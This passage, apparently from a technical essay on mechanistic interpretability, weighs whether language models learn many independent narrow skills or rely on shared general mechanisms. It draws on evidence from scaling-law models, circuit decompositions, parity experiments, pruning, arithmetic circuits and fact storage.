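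The "princess" circuit fits the intermediate picture quite well. The path that carries femaleness uses value and output pieces specific to women and female names, but the query and key pieces that direct attention to "princess" are important on almost every token. The model seems to send narrow content along a general route. This evidence comes from only one pair of closely related prompts, though, and even the 150-piece circuit is incomplete, since the adversarial test lowers its probability for "her" to 0.443.

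### What the 9,972 pieces leave out

A model that keeps just the important pieces at each token predicts text only about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The figure rises to 27 percent if the unimportant pieces have random strengths, and to 82 percent if every piece is at full strength.

If the quantization model is right, a model learns mostly common skills in the first tenth or so of training, so a decomposition that recovers only what is learned by then would miss much of the long tail of rare skills.

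The decomposition also fails under a more determined attack. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's as the adversary took more steps to choose which unimportant pieces to weaken:

| Steps | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Zero would mean identical predictions, so the pieces are not all as unimportant as the second network estimates. But even a good decomposition might not resist an adversary completely. If a model holds many circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels out. An adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise points one way, so that the remaining noise adds up. The researchers don't know how much resistance a good decomposition should have.

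How often the model uses each piece seems to be a direct test of the power law. The researchers report that the model uses the key piece above on 99.8 percent of tokens and another piece almost exclusively on emoticons. The two constantly used pieces can't be quanta in Michaud and colleagues' simple model, where even the most common quantum is used on only about 8 percent of tokens.

But the frequencies aren't a clean test, because the training penalises frequent use. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, a piece that is fully important on half of them incurs a frequency penalty of about 7.0, while two pieces that are each important on a quarter of them incur only 6.5 in total. The method therefore breaks up frequently used pieces when this doesn't harm the predictions, which changes the distribution we want to measure.

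The count of 9,972 also excludes the far end of the tail, because it includes only pieces with an average importance above one in a million. The imagined mechanism for the geography of Palau helps on one token in ten million, so it would not count even if the decomposition had found it. Bushnaq and colleagues report that average importance typically drops sharply between the pieces in use and the rest. A power law has no such drop, but the method could create one, since a very rarely used piece reduces the training loss too little to be worth keeping.

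### Models with few connections

Another way to get clearer units is to train a model that has them from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights had to be zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

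The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones that reached the same level in an ordinary model equally good at predicting code overall.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head uses the first to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections these parts have to the rest of the network. Training keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, so the other connections probably serve other predictions. Gao and colleagues also found that some parts of the circuit respond to unrelated things in other code. Even a model trained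 under heavy pressure to keep its circuits simple doesn't seem to have separate parts for every task.

Another circuit, with only four connections, determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, although the researchers describe it as counting how deeply the lists are nested. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model did fail on long lists. This suggests that, in deciding what belongs to one mechanism, size is a less useful standard than whether a description of the mechanism predicts what the model will do on inputs that the researchers did not use to find it.

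It is less clear what these results imply about ordinary models. The training discourages the tangled sharing that makes ordinary models hard to read, so it may produce cleaner circuits than those models contain. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) reports that Drori repeated the experiment and found that small, readable circuits can still misrepresent how the model computes its answers.

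### Connections that no behaviour needs

Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic studied an ordinary one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They rewrote it as a list of direct connections between human-readable units (input tokens, positions, features and output tokens). The list has about 331 million entries, over 100 times the number of weights. Each pair of units has its own entry in the list, but in the model all the connections share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions.

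Sharing so little space can create unwanted connections. When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only make the prediction worse, so other parts of the model have to outweigh it. The researchers call such connections interference weights. Measuring sharing by weights alone can therefore mislead, because superposition can link two units strongly even when no behaviour uses the link.

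Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only about 0.014 bits per token. To find out how many connections helped, Turner and colleagues removed connections from a random sample one at a time and measured the change in loss. Roughly half of the sampled connections lowered the loss on average when left in place, but the researchers estimate that 2.4 percent of all connections provide 90 percent of the total benefit and 13.6 percent provide 99 percent.

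That amounts to about 8 million connections in the first case and 45 million in the second, for a model with 2.9 million weights. The researchers suspect that this apparent tail of narrow associations is so long largely because of the units they used. The same model can have many connections or few, depending on the units used to describe it. For example, many of the useful connections may lead from tokens that end a word to tokens that begin one. Describing that pattern token by token takes a separate connection for every pair, but it would take only one connection if there were one unit for word endings and another for word beginnings.

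## Do rare skills depend on shared ones?

In the quantization model, skills are independent, so a network could learn any one of them without the others. In the intermediate view, narrow skills rely on shared ones, so a network might need the same general attention head to name the country of any capital.

### How often a model uses a shared part

Suppose that 100 skills all need the same part of a model, and the model uses each skill on 1 token in 100,000. If it never uses two of them on the same token, it uses the shared part on 100 tokens in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000. If it often uses several skills on the same token, it uses the part less often, down to 1 token in 100,000 if all 100 skills always occur together.

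In a language model, the difference between how often a part is used and how often each skill it serves is used could be far larger. With the exponent measured on Pythia, the quantization model implies that a model would use its millionth most common quantum on about one token in 40 million, but that all the quanta rarer than that would account for about 30 percent of tokens. A part that served one in 100 of those rarer quanta would be useful on about 0.3 percent of tokens, about as often as the twentieth most common quantum. A model could therefore have many rare skills and still use a few shared parts heavily, and the rare skills may even require those parts if they have prerequisites in common.

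The shared part also complicates the idea that networks learn the most useful things first. It reduces prediction loss only once the network has at least one of the narrow pieces that go with it. Unless it also helps with something simpler, nothing in training favors learning it early, however often the finished model will use it.

A network might need a simple skill only while it is learning a complex one, or it might need the simple skill's parts every time it uses the complex one. Experiments that change the training data can reveal the first kind of dependence, but researchers have to remove parts from a trained network to find the second.

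### Learning a combination of simple tasks

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied whether some skills depend on others, using a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. It extends the earlier parity task by allowing several control bits to be on at once. Each control bit has its own set of task bits, and the network must output the parity of all the sets whose control bits are on.

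In a small example with two control bits and six task bits, the first control bit could select task bits 1, 2 and 5, and the second could select bits 3, 4 and 6. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0, the answers are:

| Control bits | Selected task bits | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |

The last row is the composite task. A network can solve it by counting 1s among all six bits, or by solving both simple tasks and taking the parity of their answers.

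The main experiment used four simple tasks of four bits each, drawn from 64 task bits. The composite task had all four control bits on, so its answer depended on 16 bits. Of 40 networks trained on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the composite, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite alone learned it within 2 billion examples, even though every example they saw was of the composite task, rather than one in five.

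The simple tasks probably help by breaking a very hard search into easy ones. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, but almost 500 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has found only some of the relevant bits still performs no better than chance. Once a network has learned the four simple parities, it only has to find the parity of their four results.

If networks solve the composite this way, a second hidden layer should help, because the first can compute the simple parities and the second can combine them. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster, and 27 of 40 learned the composite, compared with 19 of those with one. Widening the single layer until both kinds had about the same number of weights did not help, and only 16 of those networks succeeded. But 16 is still far better than none, and a network with one hidden layer has no later layer in which to combine the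 simple answers. So broad training must also help in some other way, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark note.

They call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks behave like this. Developers can train some narrow systems on narrow data, and the researchers point out that self-driving cars don't need broad training in text. Parity exaggerates the effect, because partial knowledge usually helps in text prediction, so a language model may not need a simpler task to get started.

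Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, ran a similar experiment. They trained a small network on three equally common tasks. Two were parities of two bits each, and the third was the parity of all four of those bits. The network began to make progress on the third task just after it had mastered the other two. To test whether this was only because a four-bit parity is harder, they replaced the third task with the parity of four other bits. The network then took much longer to learn it. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain the order, and the two simple tasks must have helped the network learn their combination.

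The closest comparable experiment in a language model had a different result. Sahin and colleagues trained a model in a way that did little to encourage copying, and it learned non-copying tasks about as early as an ordinary model did.

### Learning in sequence without dependence

A network can also learn one skill soon after another when neither depends on the other. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn as the common one, although the difference in frequency would suggest ten times as long.

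They attribute this to how the training program turns gradients into weight changes. In plain gradient descent, each weight changes in proportion to its gradient, so a skill that is ten times rarer produces changes ten times smaller. SignGD uses only the sign of each gradient and changes every weight by the same amount. At first, the common skill determines almost all the signs. Once the network has learned that skill, the gradient from it nearly vanishes and the rarer skill determines the signs, with changes just as large as before. Adam, the standard method for training language models, behaves somewhere between the two.

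The Domino model assumes that each skill is much more common than the next, and that the network learns them strictly one at a time, spending the same number of steps, *t*₀, on each. Learning *n* skills then takes *n* · *t*₀ steps, however rare the last one is. In the quantization model, the network learns all the skills in parallel, and rarer ones take longer.

In both models, the reducible loss is proportional to n^−α when the network has learned *n* skills. In the Domino model, *n* grows in proportion to the number of training steps, *S*, so the loss falls as S^−α instead of the quantization model's S^(−α/(α+1)).

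The exponent for parameters is α in both models, so the Domino model predicts that loss falls equally fast with model size and with training steps. The table compares the two predictions with measurements from earlier studies. In the Chinchilla runs, more steps also meant more text, so the data exponent can serve as a proxy for the step exponent.

| Networks | α | Quantization model | Domino model | Measured |
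|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Multitask sparse parity | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.40 | about 0.45 |

The Domino model does much better than the quantization model on the parity task and on the refitted Chinchilla results, which the quantization model can't accommodate. On Pythia, both models' predictions are too high, and the Domino model's is slightly worse. When Liu, Liu and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with several Adam settings, the exponents depended on the settings, and those from the settings that worked best tended to lie between the two predictions.

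Language models are unlikely to learn real skills in the strict sequence. If use frequencies fall as rank to the power −1.083, the skills ranked 1,000 and 1,001 differ in frequency by about a tenth of a percent, so neither could delay the learning of the other for long. In the researchers' simulations, clear sequences appeared only for the first few skills and when frequencies fell steeply.

A final experiment shows that the delay comes from competition for the same weights, not from the rarer skill depending on the more common one. A network had to square two numbers, the second of which was zero 99 percent of the time. In almost all of 100 runs, it took at least twice as long to learn the second square as the first. When the researchers split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number, it usually learned both in about the same time.

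### The order of learning in language models

Competition and dependence can both make models learn skills in a particular order, so the order is weak evidence of either. This matters for interpreting the largest study of that order in language models, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It tracked 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them in models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, and recorded when each model first got more than 80 percent of the answers right on each task. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts a word in capitals, and their combination turns "run" into "RUNNING".

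Models reached this level on different tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. In 54 of 76 cases, they reached it on a combined task no earlier than on either of its component tasks. They reached it on the combined task before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. The researchers point out that the quantization model leaves such dependencies largely unexplored, and they take their results to show that models learn skills in a compositional order.

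But we would expect most combinations to come later even if the model used entirely separate mechanisms for them. A combined answer is right only if both steps are right, so a model that performs each step correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get 81 percent of the combinations right and barely pass the threshold. "No earlier" also includes ties, and the researchers had only about 20 checkpoints per model.

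The 22 exceptions are evidence against strict dependence, because a model that passes the test for a combination before the test for a component can't have needed to master the component first. The model may still have had the relevant operation in some form but failed to use it when tested on it alone. GPT-2 Medium similarly did not use its inhibition heads on the colour task, although they could have helped.

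The study also suggests that combining two operations requires more than the ability to do each one. Liu, Sun and colleagues predicted how accuracy on each combination would change during training from the curves of tasks with similar function vectors. When they used only the curves of simple tasks, the average error rose by about 13 percentage points. Combinations may share a step for chaining operations, which would itself be a general mechanism. The error could also have risen because combinations are similarly difficult, or because the predictions used fewer curves.

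### Separating skills by pruning

Pruning permanently removes parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller. If each skill had its own neurons, we could keep one skill's neurons and prune the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried this on small networks that had learned two families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their combination. The two families shared no task bits.

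They proceeded as follows:

1. Remove each neuron in turn and measure how much the loss on the first combination changes.
2. Delete the neurons with the smallest effect, and train briefly on the first combination to repair the damage.
3. Delete as many neurons as possible while this repair still brings accuracy on the first combination back to 98 percent.
4. Check whether a little training can also restore the second combination.

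Often it could, so the neurons that the first combination needed also held part of the mechanism for the second. The researchers call such skills entangled. Entanglement varied greatly between networks that differed only in width or random starting weights. In some networks, pruning for the first combination eliminated the second completely.

Extra training with a penalty called group lasso separated the two skills more reliably. It adds to the loss a multiple of

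R = Σ_g √(Σ_i∈g θᵢ²)

where each group *g* contains all the weights θᵢ into and out of one neuron. The penalty makes it worthwhile to shrink some neurons to nothing instead of making all of them a little smaller. After 10,000 steps of training on the first combination with this penalty, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing it, and they could no longer restore the second at any level of pruning.

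Entangled skills use the same neurons, but neither necessarily needs the other. In the parity networks, the amount of overlap depended on the random starting point, and the first skill still worked without the second. Superposition could produce this overlap even if the two skills had no operation in common. Both skills require taking the parity of three simpler results, so some networks might have used the same operation for both, but evidently they didn't have to.

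Successfully separating two skills is equally limited as evidence against sharing. If both skills had relied on a general part, pruning for the first would have kept that part and removed only the pieces exclusive to the second. A test of whether a combination depends on its own simple tasks would keep the combination and check whether the simple tasks survived too. Even that would not be conclusive, because the extra training can rearrange the network.

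The researchers also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and tried to preserve its ability to predict Python code. Group lasso again made the model easier to prune but slightly worsened its performance. After further training, deleting neurons and other parts at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest attribution scores. In one comparison, the model pruned by score returned to the original model's loss of about 1.30, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301 at the same training step.

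This suggests that the model doesn't store its knowledge of Python in a separate set of neurons, or at least not one that attribution scores can find. The scores correlated well with the true effect of removing a neuron (0.80) but hardly at all with the effect of removing a dimension of the residual stream (0.05), and the comparison above involved removing both. Further training may also have rebuilt what random pruning had destroyed. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so these results do not show whether other skills were entangled with it.

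### Simple skills inside complex ones

The induction circuit is the clearest case of a skill that relies on a simpler one whenever a model uses it, because the induction head searches information that the previous-token head has written. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this dependence in GPT-2 Small by comparing three skills: using information from the previous token, induction, and learning a task from examples in the prompt.

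Ordinary circuits are a poor basis for this comparison because every text requires several skills, and its circuit will contain parts of all of them. The researchers therefore tried to isolate each skill:

1. Split each layer into 29 components whose outputs add up exactly to the layer's own. They include the attention heads, the MLP block, and the MLP block's response to each head. Correction terms account for the fact that the response to a sum differs from the sum of the responses.
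2. Find circuits for small groups of texts that involve the skill, using existing pruning methods.
3. Do the same for two altered versions of each text. One version removes the occasion for the skill, and the other keeps only the last token.
4. Keep the chains of components, or paths, that appear in the circuit for the original text but in neither of the other two, and do so across a large share of the texts.

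For example, GPT-2 Small continues "chinese lesson 1.2: chinese" with "lesson", which requires induction. One altered version replaces the second "chinese" with "The", and the other is just "chinese".

The table gives the share of one skill's connections that another skill also uses, before and after this filtering. The example-based task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. The greater-than task was to complete a range of years, such as "from 1517 to 15", with a later year.

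| Connections | Also used for | Ordinary circuits | Skill paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Previous token | 19% | 74% |
| Learning from examples | Previous token | 6% | 81% |
| Learning from examples | Induction | 17% | 63% |
| Greater-than | Previous token | 11% | 68% |
| Greater-than | Induction | 5% | 13% |

The pattern was similar with four other pruning methods. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that complex skills include simpler ones, and that the greater-than skill includes the previous-token skill but is unrelated to induction.

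The figures don't support complete nesting. If induction contained the whole previous-token skill, it would also contain everything that greater-than shares with that skill. The last figure in the table would then be at least 68 percent, but it is 13. Showing inclusion also requires measuring the share of the simple skill's connections that appear in the complex one, and the researchers define the reverse measure.

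There is also some doubt about what the percentages count. An earlier version of the paper, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), describes the same figures as shares of paths. But it reports 589 paths for labelling reviews and 325 for the previous-token skill. The two can share at most 325 paths, and 81 percent of 589 is 477. The figures must therefore count something else, perhaps single connections that belong to many paths.

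Some of the overlap with the previous-token skill may be basic processing. Each text for that skill has only two tokens, such as "that most", which GPT-2 Small continues with "of". Filtering removes what the model does with either token alone, but it keeps anything the model does whenever it reads two tokens together. Nearly every task would require this processing, which could explain why greater-than overlaps so much with this skill and so little with induction.

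Removing paths gives more direct evidence of dependence. When researchers removed the previous-token paths, GPT-2 Small's pruned circuits gave the original prediction on only 8 percent of the induction texts, compared with 29 percent when they removed 500 random paths. Removing the induction paths did just as much damage to the previous-token predictions, but some of those paths are used by both skills. When the researchers removed only the induction paths that the previous-token skill doesn't use, 88 percent of the previous-token predictions stayed the same. Induction therefore seems to depend on the previous-token skill more than the reverse, although the last test may have removed far fewer paths.

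The 63 percent overlap between labelling reviews and induction is more informative than the previous-token figures, because the greater-than task provides a contrast, with only 13 percent overlap with induction. But Şahin and colleagues' results suggest that copying matters much more for classifying sentiment than for naming capitals. Induction may be a foundation for only the first task, even though both involve learning from examples.

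## How many rare cases can general mechanisms cover?

In GPT-2 Small, induction seems to depend on the simpler skill of using information from the previous token, which also serves other tasks. If many rare skills depend on common ones in this way, a few general mechanisms could account for much of a model's performance on rare material. How much that contributes to overall performance depends on how much of the text is rare material.

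### The size of the tail

In the quantization model, the share of uses that fall outside the *n* most frequent quanta is approximately

n^−α / (α · ζ(1+α))

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, so ζ(1+α) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^(1+α) + 1/3^(1+α) + …, which is close to 1/α + 0.58 for small α.

Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 on Pythia. With that exponent, the share outside the 1,000 most frequent quanta works out as follows:

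1. 1,000^−0.083 is 0.564.
2. ζ(1.083) is about 12.63, and 0.083 times 12.63 is 1.048.
3. 0.564 divided by 1.048 is 0.54, or 54 percent.

Hoffmann and colleagues found a parameter exponent of 0.34 for the Chinchilla runs. With that value of α, the last step becomes 0.0955 divided by 1.204, or about 8 percent. The table also includes two values of α in between.

| Source of α | α | Uses outside the top 1,000 | Uses outside the top million | Quanta needed for 90% of uses |
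|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia loss curve | 0.083 | 54% | 30% | about 600 billion |
| Joint law for size and data | 0.14 | 35% | 13% | about 8 million |
| Pythia cluster sizes | 0.24 | 17% | 3% | about 8,000 |
| Chinchilla loss curve | 0.34 | 8% | 0.8% | about 500 |

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on which exponent is right. If it is 0.34, 500 skills account for nine tenths of what a model does, which leaves little rare material for general mechanisms to cover. If it is 0.083, reaching nine tenths takes 600 billion skills. No model could learn that many one at a time, since the number is about twice the count of tokens in Pythia's training text.

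These percentages are also shares of tokens only if each token depends on a single quantum, and Michaud and colleagues think most tokens depend on several. Suppose every token depended on five quanta, drawn independently with the same frequencies. With an α of 0.083, about 98 percent of tokens would involve at least one quantum outside the top 1,000, but only 4 percent would depend on such quanta alone. General mechanisms could then help predict almost every token but would seldom be enough to predict it well.

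The table counts skills, not the parts of the model that carry them out, so it shows how many rare cases there are but not how many of them general mechanisms handle.

### Why loss curves can't settle the question

Michaud's 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, derives that the exponent of the loss curve stays the same if one quantum in every *M* is missing. Suppose a network never learns quanta *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on. Their combined frequency is M^−(1+α), or about 8 percent for an *M* of 10 and an α of 0.083, and this fixed amount raises the level at which the loss eventually settles. The rest of the tail is (M − 1)/M times its former size, so the loss still falls toward that level as n^−α.

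The same should be true if a general mechanism covers a fixed fraction of the tail, although this is an inference from Michaud's result. If the mechanism fully handles a fraction *c* of the uses at every rank, the reducible loss becomes

(1 − c) · (b − a) / (α · ζ(1+α)) · n^−α

where *b* and *a* are the losses before and after learning a quantum. Researchers who fit a curve to this see only the product of the first two factors. A network without any general coverage, where each missing skill costs half a bit, would have exactly the same loss curve as one where general mechanisms cover 90 percent of the tail and each remaining gap costs 5 bits.

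A change in that constant could have a very large effect. Covering 90 percent of the tail lowers the reducible loss by as much as learning a trillion times as many quanta if α is 0.083, or about 900 times as many if α is 0.34.

Coverage would change the exponent if it depended on rarity. If the uncovered fraction at rank *k* fell as k^−δ, so that general mechanisms handled a larger share of rarer material, the loss would fall as n^−(α+δ). Even then, the exponent alone would not be enough to determine coverage, because a value of 0.083 could come from skills with an α of 0.083 and no coverage, or from skills with an α of 0.05 and a δ of 0.033.

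When a model first acquires a general mechanism, the change can be visible in its training curve, as the bump for induction heads shows. But if every model in a comparison already has the mechanism, the curve of loss against size doesn't reveal it, so we have to look at particular kinds of rare material instead. Arithmetic is convenient because almost any given sum of two three-digit numbers is rare in text, and a single method could solve all such sums.

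### Addition by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models have no such method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion weights. In Llama3-8B, their main example, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of those blocks are enough to solve most of the problems.

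Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in an arithmetic problem, and many of the plots showed a simple pattern. For "226 − 68 =", one active neuron responds whenever the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to a number's remainder after division, to a pattern in its digits, or to the two numbers in the problem being equal. Each active neuron raises the probability of 158 only slightly, but 158 becomes the most likely answer because it fits more of the patterns than any other number does. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

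A program matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one such rule. The match could be loose, because the problems that activated a neuron had to overlap by only 60 percent with those that fitted the rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy, which started at 95 percent, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the problem reduced accuracy almost to zero.

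These rules are narrower than an algorithm but more general than a list of memorised sums. Llama3-8B uses a few thousand neurons to handle most of the roughly 500,000 additions in which both numbers and the result lie between 0 and 1,000. In combination, a hundred rules for ranges of ten consecutive numbers and ten rules for last digits could pick out any of 1,000 results. Only about 45 percent of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, and the rest are shared with other operators.

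Llama3-8B's arithmetic errors do not seem to come from a shortage of rules. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it failed, and found that more of the neurons' rules applied to the failures. In total, though, those neurons raised the right answer's probability slightly less than they did for the solved problems. The rules therefore cover rare sums, but do not always raise the right answer's probability enough.

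### Addition by rotation

Several of the same models look more systematic in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. The helix combines a position along a line with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

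On such circles, adding numbers means adding angles. For 47 + 38, this works as follows:

| Circle repeats every | Position of 47 | Position of 38 | Total turn | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Odd |
| 5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1, same as 0 | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 7/10 | 8/10 | 1 1/2, same as 1/2 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 47/100 | 38/100 | 85/100 | About 85 |

The position on the largest circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but its internal values are noisy, so the smaller circles help to distinguish 85 from 84 and 86. This procedure, the Clock algorithm, is the same for every pair of numbers, so it should cover rare sums as well as common ones.

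To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the internal representation of the first number with its nine-number helix approximation. In GPT-J, the approximation was 86 percent as effective as the original representation at restoring the preference for the right answer. It was 95 percent as effective for subtracting 23 but only 66 percent for multiplying by 1.5, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

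They then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into a prediction. One percent of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80 percent of the problems. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with curves fitted to the helix preserved about three quarters of their performance.

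The central step is still missing from this account. To turn two angles into their sum, the MLP blocks might use an identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate such a calculation in the model. They accept that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model uses together. In Llama3.1-8B, which is much more accurate than the other two models, the answer helix had less effect on the prediction.

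### How far the two accounts conflict

The two studies may be describing the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a narrow rule, but it also uses the circle that repeats every 2. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs an input that indicates the approximate result, which a shared representation of size would provide. The narrow rules could then be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, in which many neurons, each responding to part of the pattern, together add the two numbers.

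*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical treatment of these findings, combines them in a similar way. It treats addition in Llama-3.1-8B as a general circuit but notes that the circuit divides into parallel computations, all of which are needed to determine the answer.

As with the circuit for breaking lines, it is unclear how many mechanisms to count when a model does arithmetic. The answer makes little difference for rare sums, because a single method and a set of separate rules would both let the model solve a sum it has never seen. If the model uses separate rules, removing a few should damage some sums and spare others, which is roughly what Nikankin and colleagues observed. An even loss of accuracy would fit a single method better. But removing the neurons that respond to one part of a circle could also cause uneven damage, so their experiment does not rule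 out the Clock algorithm.

### Newer and larger models

Work from 2026 extends the evidence to longer sums and more models but does not show which account is right. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines sums of several ten-digit numbers. There are more than 10^29 ways to choose three such numbers, so no model can have stored the answers. The models seem to represent the carry into each column as a continuous quantity and then round it. Errors follow a repeating bathtub-shaped curve, as we would expect if they are most common when the quantity is close to a rounding boundary. Errors are also more likely when the model adds more numbers at once.

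*The Shape of Addition* calls this rounding a "universal mechanistic primitive". It shows similar structure in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, which are small compared with leading models. The finding is useful mainly because it shows how a general method can fail. An algorithm that runs on noisy quantities makes mistakes, which weakens the contrast Nikankin and colleagues draw between imperfect accuracy and the reliability of a true algorithm.

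A larger model also does not necessarily switch to the procedure people learn at school. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add four three-digit numbers and found that they learned the digits of the answer in the reverse of the human order. The pattern persisted when the models grew from about 10 million to 100 million weights, and it also appeared in a fine-tuned Pythia model with a billion weights. Training on worked examples that split the numbers into hundreds, tens and units changed the models' approach but did not remove the problem.

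*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* covers the widest range of model sizes, with 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights. It tests sums written in words, which are a good example of rare material that an existing mechanism could cover. For each sum, the researchers measured how much the model relied on the neurons that mattered most for sums in numerals. In English, heavier reliance was correlated with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models, and the median correlation was 0.38. Where a model hardly used those neurons, its accuracy was close to zero.

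In Llama-3.1-8B, the relation remained after the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, so differences in how hard the sums are probably don't fully explain it. The relation suggests that the common mechanism can cover the rare format, but only when the format activates it. Even then, the model often gets the sum wrong, so a mechanism may cover fewer cases in practice than it could in principle.

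The researchers caution that they identified a set of neurons, not the procedure those neurons carry out, so their study is consistent with both a bag of narrow rules and the Clock algorithm. In models with tens of billions of weights, the best evidence for either account is still Nikankin and colleagues' removal experiment on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. Narrow rules mattered there in much the same way as in the smaller models, but the experiment did not test for a helix.

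### Facts that no rule can generate

A model that can add doesn't need to store the answer to 347 + 286, but it can't work out from general rules that Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau. There are about 195 countries, so picking out the right one takes 7.6 bits of information if all are equally likely. If the spelling of the name suggests a Pacific island country, about 12 candidates remain, and picking among them takes 3.6 bits. General knowledge therefore supplies 4 bits, and the other 3.6 have to come from information specific to Palau.

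Some facts need less storage because a model could guess them by copying, such as which country Guatemala City is in. And if a long guide to Palau mentions the capital twenty times, only the first mention requires recall, because an induction head can copy the name after that. General mechanisms can therefore cover much of the text about rare facts while adding little to the facts a model stores.

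We can separate recall into a lookup operation, which different facts might share, and the stored content. The most direct evidence for a shared lookup is Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the features that promote capitals worked for California as well as for Texas. Function-vector heads, which also contribute to tasks such as naming capitals, may be shared too.

A common description of MLP blocks, which Nikankin and colleagues take from Geva and colleagues (2021), treats each neuron as an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights respond to a topic or phrase, and its output weights make suitable continuations more likely. Every entry works this way because of how an MLP block is designed, so experiments are still needed to show whether a model has learned to use the same parts for the capital of Palau as for the capital of Peru.

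Evidence for narrow storage comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public, as follows:

1. Record the inputs to each MLP weight matrix, and the gradients at its output, over about 20 million tokens.
2. Use these to split the matrix into rank-one pieces, and estimate each piece's curvature, which is how sharply the average loss rises when the weights change in that direction.
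3. Delete the pieces with the lowest curvature.

Average curvature is high for pieces of the model that matter to many texts and low for pieces that matter to only a few, however important they are for those few. In one layer, passages the model had memorised word for word activated the lower half of the pieces, ranked by curvature, 23 percent more strongly than ordinary text did. Ordinary text activated the top tenth 26 percent more strongly than memorised passages did.

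Deleting the low-curvature pieces made the model worse at recalling facts from memory, but had little effect on its logical reasoning or its ability to answer questions whose answers were in the prompt. We would expect this if facts occupy narrow, rarely used parts of the weights while a general mechanism retrieves material from the context.

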